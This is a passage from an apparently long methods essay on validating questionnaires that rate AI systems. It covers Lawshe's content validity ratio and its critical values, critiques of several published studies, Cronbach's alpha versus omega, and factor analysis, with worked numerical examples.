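| Experts | "Essential" votes needed | Critical CVR | Chance of that many votes or more | Lower bound if all experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.59 |
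| 8 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.011 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.021 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.91 |

The critical CVR mostly falls as the panel grows, but not smoothly, because votes come in whole numbers. Panels of 10 and 11 both need nine votes, so adding an eleventh expert allows a second dissenter. Adding a thirteenth expert to a panel of 12 likewise allows one more dissenter. Ayre and Scally point out that developers can choose the panel size with this in mind.

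With 40 experts, an item needs 26 "essential" votes (65%) to pass. Passing is evidence only that more than half of such experts would call the item essential, and a large panel can establish this even when many members disagree. Developers with large panels should therefore set a higher minimum.

Much of the usual advice comes from Lynn's *Determination and Quantification of Content Validity* (1986), which recommends at least three experts and describes more than ten as probably unnecessary. It requires panels of five or fewer to be unanimous and larger panels to reach an I-CVI of at least 0.78. This is sensible for deciding which items to drop before testing them on users, but the 0.78 describes only the panel. The lower bound on agreement among all experts doesn't reach 0.78 until 15 experts are unanimous. When one member of a panel of ten dissents, the I-CVI is 0.90 and the lower bound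 is about 0.56. With one dissenter among six, the least favorable result in the nursing questionnaire, the lower bound is about 0.36.

The R function *aikenV* calculates a confidence interval for Aiken's V from the normal distribution. By the standard formula, the V of 0.73 for "easy to understand" has a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.89. The formula treats five ratings on a four-point scale as 15 separate yes-or-no answers, so the interval is probably too narrow if the experts are sharply divided. The software described in the R-universe manual instead draws new panels at random from the experts who took part and recalculates V each time. This method works poorly for a small panel that agrees completely. If all five experts gave a 4, every redrawn panel also consists of 4s, so the interval has no width.

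All these calculations assume that the panel is a random sample of experts, which it almost never is. Experts who trained together or work in the same field tend to share opinions, so ten of them may provide less information than ten independent ones. The intervals are best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty for a panel of that size.

The number of experts also affects the chance that someone notices a missing topic. On the CES-LCC panel, one of the 16 experts noticed that memory was missing. If about one expert in 16 would notice any given gap, a panel of five would have a 28% chance of finding it, and a panel of ten a 48% chance. One case is a weak basis for this estimate, but it suggests that a panel large enough for relevance ratings may still be too small to find gaps.

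Five experts are enough to remove poor items from an early draft. For a form that hospitals will use to choose between products, 10 to 15 experts from several professions would be a better target. The developers should publish the votes for each item so that readers can calculate the content validity figures.

### The FALCON-AI threshold

*Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (Song, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire on which university teachers and staff rate their own AI skills. Although it measures people, its developers reviewed the items the same way developers of forms that rate AI systems do. They wrote 43 items and interviewed four human experts about them. ChatGPT, as a fifth reviewer, answered the same questions.

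Song and colleagues state that the minimum CVR for a panel of five is 0.49 at the 5% level, and credit Ayre and Scally. But Ayre and Scally's table gives a minimum of 1.00 for five experts, and 0.49 does not appear for any panel size. Five votes can produce only six CVRs (−1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1), so a threshold of 0.49 requires at least four votes out of five. As shown above, experts voting by coin toss would reach that 19% of the time.

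The 0.49 threshold probably comes from the wrong row of Lawshe's original table. For panels of ten or more, Ayre and Scally could reproduce Lawshe's values with the formula (z√N + 1)/N, where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. For 15 experts this gives (1.645 × 3.873 + 1)/15 = 0.49. A panel of 15 could have used this threshold safely. Eleven votes give a CVR of 0.47 and 12 give 0.60, so the panel would need 12 votes, the same as in the exact table.

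Zare, Khosravi and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric evaluation of an instrument measuring artificial intelligence utilization in decision-making domains*, had 20 experts review a questionnaire on how far Iranian healthcare organizations use AI. They used the table's row for 20 experts, which sets a minimum CVR of 0.42. The exact critical value is 0.50, but both thresholds lead to the same decisions, because 14 votes give a CVR of 0.40 and 15 give 0.50.

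Ayre and Scally found that Lawshe's values for panels of fewer than ten agree with the exact ones apart from rounding, and that questionnaires relying on them remain valid. Song and colleagues, however, did not use Lawshe's values, which they describe as too conservative for small panels.

Wilson, Pan and Schumsky proposed lower values in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*. They recalculated Lawshe's table because nobody knew how his colleague Lowell Schipper had produced it, and both men had died. Ayre and Scally found two errors in the new table and advise against using it. Wilson and colleagues had misread the output of a spreadsheet function, which made the number of experts who must agree one too low (11 instead of 12 for a panel of 15). They had also apparently left out a standard correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number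 votes. Even without the correction, the formula gives 1.645/√5 = 0.74 for five experts, which four of the five votes would not reach.

With 43 items, the difference between requiring four votes and requiring five matters. If all five reviewers had voted at random, about eight items would have received at least four votes, and one or two would have received all five. The reviewers did not vote at random, but the four-vote threshold still gives little protection against a weak item. Including ChatGPT as the fifth reviewer also matters, because the four human experts alone could not have passed any item at the 5% level. Four people voting at random would all approve an item one time in 16, or about 6%.

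Song and colleagues compare the average CVR over all items, 0.58, with their minimum of 0.49. The minimum applies to single items, so an average above it does not show that every item passed. An average below 0.60 means that at least one item had three votes or fewer and failed even the lenient threshold. The paper does not give the CVRs of individual items, so readers cannot tell how many passed or whether the weak ones were kept.

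It was also easier than usual for an item to get a high I-CVI in this study. Experts used a three-point scale, on which the middle point meant that the item needed a minor revision to be relevant. Song and colleagues counted that rating as approval, so only a rating of "not relevant" lowered an item's I-CVI. They report scale-level figures of 0.94 for clarity and 0.95 for relevance, and say they eliminated 13 items with an I-CVI below 0.70.

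These numbers are hard to reconcile. With five reviewers, an I-CVI below 0.70 requires at least two low ratings, so 13 such items require at least 26. But averages of 0.94 and 0.95 over all 43 items imply only about 24 low ratings on the two criteria combined. Perhaps the averages cover only the items that were kept, or some items were removed for other reasons. If the averages cover only the kept items, they are high partly because the items that would have lowered them were removed.

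Song and colleagues removed 13 of 43 items, which left 30, but the version they tested on users had 39 because they split items that contained more than one idea. Splitting was a good decision, but they report no second round in which reviewers rated the new wording.

### Acceptable indices with almost no agreement

*Chatbots’ Role in Generating Single Best Answer Questions for Undergraduate Medical Student* (Abouzeid, Wassef and colleagues, 2025) used content validity indices to judge questions written by AI systems. Three researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Bing to write multiple-choice questions for ten learning objectives in a medical course. Seven faculty members then reviewed 39 of the questions, one per chatbot for each objective (Bing produced nothing for one objective).

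The item-level content validity indices (I-CVIs) ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. The scale-level figures ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, above the cut-off of 0.80 that Abouzeid and colleagues used. But Krippendorff's alpha was 0.016, barely above chance agreement, with a 95% interval from −0.066 to 0.116.

The I-CVI and Krippendorff's alpha seem to be based on different ratings. The paper describes the I-CVI as based on the assessors' judgments of clarity and relevance. It does not specify which scores were used for alpha, but the most likely are the 1-to-4 scores described directly before it, which rate the clarity of each question and the accuracy of its information, answers, justification and educational level.

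Both results could hold for the same ratings. Gemini's I-CVIs imply that all seven assessors approved four of its ten questions and that one assessor dissented on each of the other six, for 64 approvals out of 70 votes. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the rate at which pairs of assessors disagreed about a question, divided by the rate expected if the votes were shuffled at random among the questions. On a question with one dissenter, 6 of the 21 pairs disagree, so the average disagreement over the ten questions is 0.6 × 6/21 = 0.171. Shuffled votes would give 2 × 64 × 6/(70 × 69) = 0.159. Alpha is 1 − 0.171/0.159, or about −0.08.

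The same 70 votes therefore give an average I-CVI of 0.91 and an alpha slightly below zero. The assessors approved of nearly everything, and their few objections were spread across the questions. A medical school could conclude that most of its assessors would find these questions relevant. It could not use the objections to identify the weak questions, because another seven assessors might well object to different ones.

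The indices do not separate the chatbots any better. The experts unanimously approved every chatbot's questions on the first four objectives, and nearly all the other questions had exactly one dissenter. The 1-to-4 scores were also clustered near the top, with averages between 3.20 and 3.91, and no chatbot differed significantly from another in pairwise comparisons.

Bing's scale-level figure is 0.83, compared with 0.90 or 0.91 for the other chatbots. Its nine I-CVIs average 0.92, but their sum divided by ten is 0.83, so Abouzeid and colleagues apparently counted the missing question as a zero. Penalizing a chatbot for failing to answer is reasonable, but the figure then combines that failure with the quality of the questions it did write. On this index alone, Bing's nine questions were as good as those of the other chatbots, although its average scores for clarity and accuracy were lower.

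The paper labels the scale-level figures S-CVI/UA, but they match the average, not universal agreement. The seven assessors unanimously approved four of the nine questions from Bing and four of the ten from each of the other three chatbots, so true universal agreement is 0.44 for Bing and 0.40 for the others. All four chatbots would have failed the 0.80 cut-off that Abouzeid and colleagues chose for universal agreement.

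## How Cronbach's alpha is computed and what it estimates

Expert review leaves developers with a set of items that look relevant. They then give the questionnaire to a group of respondents, check whether answers to the different items rise and fall together, and nearly always summarize the result as Cronbach's alpha. McNeish (2017), in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here*, found 118 recent articles in three leading psychology journals that reported this kind of reliability for their scales, and 109 of them (92%) reported alpha alone.

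### The formula and a worked example

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Here k is the number of items, and the total is the sum of one respondent's answers. Suppose five people rate a chatbot on three items, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
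| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.3 |

The item variances add up to 5.3, so alpha = 3/2 × (1 − 5.3/13.3), or about 0.90.

The totals vary far more than the items do separately because the items move together. Respondent A is above average on all three items and E is below average on all three, so their totals are far apart. The variance of a total equals the sum of the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of items. Covariance is positive when people who score high on one item tend to score high on the other. In the table, the three covariances are 1.25, 2.00 and 0.75, which add up to 4.0. Twice that is 8.0, the difference between the variance of the totals (13.3) and the sum of the item variances (5.3).

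Now suppose each item received the same five answers but from different people, so that the five rows read (5,2,2), (4,4,5), (3,3,4), (2,4,2) and (1,2,4). The item variances still add up to 5.3, but the variance of the total falls to 5.3 as well, so alpha is zero.

The factor k/(k − 1) accounts for the true-score variance within the item variances. The variances and covariances of three items form a grid of nine cells, with the item variances on the diagonal and each covariance appearing twice off it. Classical test theory assumes that the errors of different items are uncorrelated, so the covariances contain only true-score variance. The diagonal cells contain both true-score variance and error, which can't be separated using a single round of answers. Revelle and Zinbarg explain in *Coefficients alpha, beta, omega and the glb* that alpha uses the average covariance as an estimate of each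 item's true-score variance. The average here is 1.33, so the estimated true-score variance of the total score is 9 × 1.33 = 12.0. Dividing this by the total score's variance, 13.3, again gives 0.90.

Alpha therefore estimates the reliability of the totals. It also approximates the correlation between these totals and those from a second, equivalent three-item form. Because the rows here are people, an alpha of 0.90 reflects how well the form distinguishes between people, not between chatbots.

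Alpha reflects only the error that comes from using one set of items instead of another. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, points out that it does not measure stability over time. If a respondent's good mood raises their ratings on every item, the increase counts toward the true score, even if they would have given lower ratings a week later.

Lee Cronbach popularized alpha in 1951 but did not invent it. Before then, researchers mostly split a test into halves, correlated the two half scores and corrected the result for the halved length with a formula that Spearman and Brown had each published in 1910. The result depended on which split they chose, and ten items can be split into equal halves in 126 ways. Kuder and Richardson published a version of alpha for right-or-wrong items in 1937, and Guttman derived the general formula in 1945 as the third of six lower limits on reliability.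 *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* traces the first use for items with more than two possible scores to Jackson and Ferguson, in 1941. Cronbach showed that alpha is the average of the split-half results over all equal splits, provided the split-half formula allows the halves to differ in variance.

### Standardized alpha and the number of items

Many programs also print a standardized alpha, which uses correlations in place of covariances:

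standardized alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between pairs of items. In the table r is 0.76, which gives a standardized alpha of 0.91, compared with an unstandardized alpha of 0.90. The gap can be wider when some items vary much more than others. Cortina recommends the standardized form only if the developers standardize the item scores before adding them up, which few questionnaires call for. *The Relationship Between Unstandardized and Standardized Alpha, True Reliability* warns that researchers who see both figures may be tempted to report the larger one.

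The standardized formula makes it easy to see how much the length of a scale matters. These are the values for an average correlation of 0.3, which is modest:

| Items | Standardized alpha |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

Alpha rises with the number of items, even if the items are no better. In Cortina's comparison, a three-item scale needs an average correlation between items of 0.57 to reach an alpha of 0.80, while a ten-item scale needs only about half that. With 21 items, an average correlation of 0.1 is enough for an alpha of 0.70.

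Alpha rightly rises with the number of items, because random errors cancel when a researcher adds up more answers. A total from 20 mediocre items contains proportionally less noise than a total from five. But alpha is a poor guide to the quality of the items unless the reader also knows how many there are. If the 0.879 reported for PDSQI-9, the form for AI-written clinical summaries, covers all nine items, it corresponds to an average correlation between items of roughly 0.45. A 30-item questionnaire would reach the same alpha with an average correlation of about 0.2.

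### Equal loadings and the lower bound

Alpha equals reliability under two conditions. First, the average covariance between items must equal the items' average true-score variance, because alpha uses that covariance in place of each item's true-score variance on the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Second, the items' measurement errors must be uncorrelated.

The variance of the difference between two items' true scores equals the sum of their true-score variances minus twice their covariance. Because a variance can't be negative, the covariance is never more than the average of the two variances. The same holds for the averages over all pairs, so the average covariance, which alpha puts on the diagonal, is either equal to the average true-score variance or too small. It is equal only when the true scores of any two items differ by the same amount for every respondent, for example when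 item 1 always runs half a point above item 2. Psychometricians call such items *essentially tau-equivalent* (the Greek letter tau is the symbol for the true score).

In factor analysis, this means that the items have equal *loadings*. A loading measures how strongly an item reflects the construct, and for standardized items that measure one construct it is the correlation between the item and the construct. Real items rarely have equal loadings, so alpha is usually somewhat lower than reliability, which is why textbooks call it a lower bound. The bound holds for the whole population, so alpha from one sample can still be higher than the true reliability by chance.

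Alpha can fall far below a scale's reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, illustrate this with an admittedly nonsensical scale that adds up people's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three have little to do with one another, so alpha is close to zero. But each would come out nearly the same on a second measurement, so the reliability of the sum is close to 1. Skilled developers don't write scales like that, and when items measure one thing about equally well, alpha is only slightly below reliability.

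McNeish explains that having few answer options can also lower alpha, because the correlations between items come out smaller than those between the opinions behind them. He mentions advice to use seven options if alpha is the goal, but most forms that rate AI systems have five options. Software can estimate the correlations between the underlying opinions by assuming the opinions are normally distributed. Alpha computed from those correlations is higher, but it describes the reliability of finely graded scores that the form doesn't record.

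### Omega

Omega does not assume equal loadings. The researcher first fits a factor model, which estimates a loading and an error variance for each item, and then calculates:

omega = (sum of the loadings)² / ((sum of the loadings)² + sum of the error variances)

The ratio is the proportion of the total score's variance that the construct contributes. Suppose a short questionnaire on trust in a chatbot has four standardized items.

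| Item | Loading | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| I trust its answers | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Its answers are dependable | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| It admits when it is unsure | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| It protects my data | 0.3 | 0.91 |

Each error variance is 1 minus the squared loading. The loadings add up to 2.4, whose square is 5.76, and the error variances add up to 2.30, so the variance of the total score is 8.06. Omega is 5.76/8.06, or about 0.71. The four items each have a variance of 1, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.06), or about 0.67. If the loadings were equal, the two formulas would give the same number.

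Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum, so this questionnaire passes with omega and fails with alpha, even though both are calculated from the same answers. Guttman's second lower bound, which is never smaller than alpha, is 0.695 and would pass if rounded to two decimal places.

Differences of this size are common, and larger ones are possible. *On the relationship between coefficient alpha and composite reliability* compares 2,524 published pairs of alpha and composite reliability (another name for omega), which averaged 0.84 and 0.86. McNeish cites a simulation in which alpha fell as much as 20% below the true value, so a scale with a reliability of 0.70 could have an alpha in the mid-0.50s. He adds that the shortfall is greatest for scales with fewer than ten items, which include many forms for rating AI.

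Omega also has problems, including with small samples. The three items in the first example fit a one-factor model exactly only if the construct contributes a variance of 3.33 to item 1 (1.25 × 2.00 / 0.75). The total variance of item 1 is only 2.5, so its error variance would have to be negative, which is impossible. Five respondents are far too few for a real study, but alpha for the same data was a respectable 0.90, with no sign of a problem.

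There are also several omegas. *Omega total* counts the variance from every factor that items share, and *omega hierarchical* counts only the variance from a factor common to all of them. In one artificial dataset that Revelle and Zinbarg analyzed, alpha was 0.533, omega total was 0.889 and omega hierarchical was 0.049. Omega total can also vary with the software. McNeish found that two R packages use different models for it and can give different values. If a paper reports only "omega = 0.85", readers can't tell which version it used. *Your Coefficient Alpha Is Probably Wrong, but Which Coefficient Omega Is Right?* is a tutorial on choosing among them.

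### Errors that go together

The second condition is that the errors of different items are uncorrelated. Suppose the developers of the trust questionnaire add a fifth item, "It tells me when it does not know," which nearly repeats the third and has the same loading of 0.4. A respondent who misreads one will probably misread the other, so answers to the two items correlate at 0.8, far above the 0.16 that their loadings account for.

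With the fifth item, the variance of the total is 12.26, and alpha rises from 0.67 to 0.74. The five loadings add up to 2.8, so the construct contributes 2.8² = 7.84 of that variance, or 64%, down from 71% with four items. The extra item raised alpha even though it made the total a worse measure of trust. Alpha is now well above the construct's share of the variance, so it is not a lower bound on that share.

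Correlated errors can come from similar wording, the order of the items or changes in how people feel while they fill in the form. Raykov (2004) notes that they can make alpha too low or too high. McNeish writes that the correlations are often positive, which makes alpha too high, by as much as 20% in one study he cites. Omega is then also too high unless the researcher adds the correlated errors to the factor model.

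Sijtsma and Pfadt argue that alpha cannot exceed reliability even in this case, because the true score in classical test theory includes everything that would recur if the same people answered the same form under the same conditions. If the respondents would misread the two similar items in the same way every time, the misreading is part of the true score. Counting it adds 2.56 to the true-score variance of the five-item total, so the total's reliability is (7.84 + 2.56)/12.26, or about 0.85, and an alpha of 0.74 is again a lower bound.

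Both calculations are correct, but one shows whether the scores would recur and the other shows how much of their variation reflects trust. People who rate AI systems usually need the latter, because raters' biases also make scores recur.

Omega helps only partly with this problem. A factor model can identify an error that two or three items share, because those items correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest. But if fluent writing raises the ratings on every item of a form about accuracy, the model can't separate that effect from accuracy and includes it in the common factor. Both alpha and omega then overestimate how reliably the form measures accuracy.

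### Where 0.70 comes from

Researchers who want a minimum for alpha usually cite *Psychometric Theory*, a textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally wrote that a reliability of 0.70 was enough in the early stages of research, when a scientist wants to find out without much time or effort whether an idea is worth pursuing. The first edition, in 1967, had put that figure at 0.50 to 0.60. He recommended 0.80 for basic research. For scores used to make important decisions about individuals, he set the minimum at 0.90 and called 0.95 desirable.

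Later writers kept the lowest cutoff, 0.70, and dropped the conditions attached to it. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels traced this cutoff and three other rules of thumb back to the works cited for them, and found some truth behind each. Cortina complained in 1993 that researchers presented an alpha above 0.70 without interpreting it and seldom tried to improve the scale further.

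The higher thresholds have critics as well. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it misguided to say that a test measures individuals precisely once its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90. Researchers should look instead at the *standard error of measurement*, which puts the error in points on the scale:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the total × √(1 − reliability)

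The totals in the first example have a standard deviation of 3.65. If reliability is 0.90, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so a 95% range extends roughly 2.2 points either way. Respondent C, who scored 9, might have a true score anywhere from about 7 to 11. That range is wide for a form scored from 3 to 15, even though the reliability is 0.20 above the usual minimum.

Cortina writes that the reliability a measure needs depends on the decision it will be used for, and that finer distinctions require higher reliability. For example, the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college admission exam, can distinguish a score of 750 from one of 450 but not from one of 749.

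A fixed minimum also encourages developers to raise alpha without improving the questionnaire. The four-item trust scale has an alpha of 0.67. Adding a paraphrase of an existing item raises it to 0.74, and deleting the item on data protection raises it to 0.72. Statistical programs make deletion tempting because they list the alpha that would result from dropping each item. But without the data protection item, the scale doesn't cover privacy. It would be better to keep the item, report 0.67 and let readers judge, or to write more items on privacy so that the scale measures it fairly.

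### The dispute over alpha

Psychometricians have criticized alpha for decades. Sijtsma (2008) sharpened the criticism in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, arguing that alpha can't equal the reliability of a test score under the usual assumptions about error, and that people mostly use it to measure internal consistency even though it is unrelated to the test's internal structure. He preferred the *greatest lower bound*, the smallest reliability consistent with the observed covariances.

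Revelle and Zinbarg agreed with the criticism of alpha but did not accept the greatest lower bound as its replacement. They compared 13 coefficients on nine datasets. Omega total was the highest in most of the datasets, and the greatest lower bound was never the highest. They also objected that the greatest lower bound was hard for ordinary researchers to compute, while omega was available in free software.

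The highest reliability estimate is not necessarily the most accurate, which weakens comparisons that favor the highest one. Omega total can exceed the greatest lower bound because it also assumes that a particular factor model is correct. For one four-item scale, omega total was 0.859, compared with 0.676 for alpha and 0.696 for the greatest lower bound, and much of that gain depends on the factor model.

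They were right about the greatest lower bound, though for a reason that emerged later. Sijtsma and Pfadt describe simulations by Oosterwijk, Van der Ark and Sijtsma in which this bound and a similar coefficient overestimated reliability in 78% to 100% of samples, with sample sizes from 50 to 1,000 respondents. Both methods search for the most favorable or extreme solution in the data and so pick up chance patterns. Sijtsma, who had recommended the greatest lower bound, now advised great restraint in using it.

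McNeish argues for abandoning alpha because its assumptions rarely hold and the alternatives give justifiably higher estimates with weaker assumptions. But higher estimates are an odd attraction in a field where developers already want their scales to look good. Sijtsma and Pfadt argue nearly the opposite, that an estimate that errs slightly low offers mild protection against optimism. This protection works when loadings are unequal but fails when shared errors push alpha up, which is the more serious risk on a form with several similarly worded items.

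In *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We Still Need You!* (2019), Raykov and Marcoulides replied to McNeish that alpha remains a dependable estimate when the items measure one construct, their errors are uncorrelated and their loadings are high and similar. For example, four such items with loadings of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 have an alpha of 0.815 and an omega of 0.817. But a researcher has to fit a factor model to learn that the loadings are similar, and computing omega from that model takes only one more line of code.

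Cronbach rejected the lower-bound interpretation of alpha. In *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, Ellis quotes his later view that the shortfall is a small mathematical detail "of no consequence". Cronbach regarded the items as a random sample from a larger pool, and alpha as an estimate of the correlation between two scales drawn from that pool. This interpretation is attractive for AI questionnaires, whose items matter only for what they represent, but developers don't choose items at random. Hegemann and colleagues chose their 13 items largely by statistical criteria, and items chosen because they correlate well will have a higher alpha than 13 random items from the same pool.

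In *Rejoinder*, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) had come to think that the choice of reliability method matters little compared with sound test construction. That is true of most well-made scales, where alpha and omega differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. For other scales, developers can publish the variances and covariances of their items along with the number of respondents. A nine-item scale has only 45 variances and covariances, and any reader can use them to calculate alpha, fit a factor model and check whether two items are suspiciously highly correlated.

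## What a high alpha leaves open

Cronbach's alpha reduces the relationships among a scale's items to one average, so it does not show which items correlate with each other. Suppose a 12-item form for rating chatbots has six items on accuracy and six on politeness. Any two items from the same set correlate at 0.5, and items from different sets do not correlate. If the items are standardized, their variances add up to 12. Each of the 30 same-set pairs adds twice its correlation, or 1.0, to the variance of the total score. The total score therefore has a variance of 42, and alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 12/42), or about 0.78.

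Suppose a questionnaire rates chatbots on accuracy and courtesy, and its alpha is well above the usual minimum of 0.70 even though the two qualities are unrelated. An accurate but rude chatbot can get the same total as a courteous one that is often wrong, so the total score is hard to interpret. If the researcher scores the two sets of items separately, each has an alpha of 0.86, which is higher than the full questionnaire's even though each set has half as many items.

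Cortina calculated alpha for scales with different numbers of items and unrelated topics. These are his values when items on the same topic correlate at 0.5:

| Items | One topic | Two unrelated topics | Three unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

With 18 items, even three unrelated topics give an alpha above 0.70. Topics on a real form usually correlate somewhat, which raises alpha further. Cortina also describes a 1977 simulation by Green, Lissitz and Mulaik in which ten items reflected five unrelated factors, two factors per item. A third of the item pairs did not correlate, but alpha was 0.81.

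Cortina separates internal consistency, meaning that items are related to one another, from homogeneity, meaning that they all measure one thing. Homogeneity requires internal consistency, but a scale can be internally consistent without being homogeneous. He suggests looking at how much the correlations between items vary. For example, four items that all correlate at 0.3 have a standardized alpha of 0.63. So do four items that form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.7 within each pair and 0.1 between them. The equal correlations fit a single topic, while the mix of high and low ones suggests two.

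### How to read a factor analysis

A factor is an underlying quality that makes items correlate. Factor analysis predicts the correlation between two items from their loadings, and if both items reflect the same single factor, the prediction is the product of those loadings. In the 12-item example, each accuracy item has a loading of 0.71 on one factor and 0 on the other, and the politeness items have the reverse. The predicted correlation is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50 between two accuracy items and 0 between an accuracy item and a politeness item, so two factors reproduce the data.

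In an *exploratory* factor analysis, the researcher does not specify in advance which items belong together. To choose the number of factors, researchers look at the eigenvalues, which show roughly how many items' worth of variance each successive factor accounts for. The two largest eigenvalues in the example are both 3.5, and the other ten are 0.5. If all 12 items instead correlated equally at 0.227, alpha would still be 0.78 and the largest eigenvalue would still be 3.5, but the second would be only 0.77. Many researchers keep factors with eigenvalues above 1. A better method, parallel analysis, keeps factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size.

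In a *confirmatory* factor analysis, the researcher states beforehand which items belong to which factor. The software then estimates the loadings and how closely the model's predictions match the data. Ideally, the respondents are different from those in the exploratory analysis, because a model usually fits the data it was based on better than new data.

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, developed a 16-item scale of laypeople's trust in medical AI, with two items for each of eight dimensions, such as reliability, helpfulness and faith. Each of 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched a two-minute video of an app that detects cancer or assesses health, and then filled in the scale. Alpha for all 16 items was 0.948. The researchers fitted a one-factor model and an eight-factor model.

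| Fit index | What it measures | Cut-off | One factor | Eight factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Improvement over a model in which no items correlate | above 0.95 | 0.836 | 0.987 |
| TLI | The same, with a penalty for complicated models | above 0.95 | 0.811 | 0.979 |
| RMSEA | Misfit relative to the simplicity of the model | below 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.046 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between observed and predicted correlations | below 0.08 | 0.068 | 0.023 |

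The one-factor model fails on three of the four fit indices, so an alpha of 0.948 does not mean that the scale measures one thing. Researchers also report a chi-square test of whether the model fits exactly, but with several hundred respondents the test tends to reject models that are only slightly wrong.

The eight-factor result also needs some caution. That model estimates 28 correlations among the factors that the one-factor model doesn't, which gives it more freedom to fit the data. The 16 items also have an average loading of 0.74 on the single factor, so they share a great deal of variance. The respondents seem to have had a general attitude to the app along with more specific opinions. Larasati and colleagues acknowledge that the one-factor model does not fit, but they still count the overall alpha as evidence of reliability. Omega hierarchical would have been a better figure for the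 total score.

*Measurement practices in user experience (UX) research* (2024) covers 60 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Only 20 of them reported alpha, two reported an exploratory factor analysis and four reported a confirmatory one. In 33 papers, the researchers had changed a published scale, for example by rewording or omitting items, and 21 of those papers reported no check of the changed scale's quality.

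### Items that repeat one another

Paraphrased items raise alpha, as in the hypothetical trust questionnaire above. Ten wordings of one question that correlate with each other at 0.9 would have an alpha of 0.99 but cover no more content than one of them.

Shared wording may also explain part of the eight-factor result. Both helpfulness items in the medical AI scale are about whether the system's help is effective and responsive. Both items on the institution's credibility mention that it is reputable. The credibility pair has an alpha of 0.91, the highest of the eight, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84 between the two items. Two items that share their main words can form a "factor" even if respondents don't think of their subject as separate from the rest.

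Readers can check for repetition even when a paper reports only alpha and the number of items, k. The standardized formula, solved for the average correlation, gives:

average correlation = alpha / (k − (k − 1) × alpha)

If a five-item scale has an alpha of 0.94, the average correlation between its items is about 0.76. Items on different aspects of a chatbot rarely correlate so strongly, so a value this high is a good reason to check the wording for items that repeat one another.

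Developers can remove repetitive items, although this usually lowers alpha. For example, *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals’ trust in Large Language Models* (2025) reports testing the Trust-In-LLMs Index on 1,000 people in the United States, finding two factors in their answers, and removing two items as redundant.

### Dropping the item that does not fit

Deleting an item can do more harm than adding a repetitive one, because it can change which chatbot scores highest. Suppose users rate chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for being clear, well organized, helpful, pleasant to read and free of made-up facts. The first four items correlate with one another at 0.6, but the item on made-up facts correlates with each of them at only 0.1. Deleting that item raises alpha from 0.77 to 0.86.

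A developer who follows the statistics will delete the item. A factor analysis gives no protection, because the item's loading on the common factor is only about 0.13, and many developers drop items with loadings below 0.3 or 0.4. These are the average ratings of two chatbots:

| Item | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Well organized | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Helpful | 4.6 | 4.2 |
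| Pleasant to read | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Does not make up facts | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Average of all five | 4.08 | 4.18 |
| Average without the last item | 4.60 | 4.10 |

With the item, Chatbot B is slightly ahead. Without it, Chatbot A wins easily, and the developer can report a more "reliable" scale.

The low correlation could have two different causes, and the alpha that software prints for each possible deletion is the same for both. Ordinary users may be unable to recognize an invented fact, in which case their answers are mostly guesses. The remedy is to give the item to raters who can check, such as physicians who compare a summary with the patient's notes. Or users may recognize invented facts, but well-written answers contain them about as often as badly written ones. Then the low correlation is a useful finding, and the developer should report factual accuracy as a separate score, ideally with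 three or four items of its own.

### A general impression that colors every answer

People who like a product tend to rate all its qualities highly, including those they know nothing about. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*. Suppose users rate a chatbot on eight qualities they cannot observe, and general liking accounts for 55% of the variance of each rating, with the rest being noise. Any two items then correlate at 0.55, and the standardized alpha is 0.91.

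PT-LLM-8, a scale of the perceived trustworthiness of large language models, has the same figures. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025) wrote one item for each of eight dimensions: truthfulness, privacy, fairness, safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. They adapted the dimensions from TrustLLM, a framework for testing models on benchmarks. Each item completes the phrase "I trust my primary LLM will", and respondents rate it from 0 to 10 for the model they use most.

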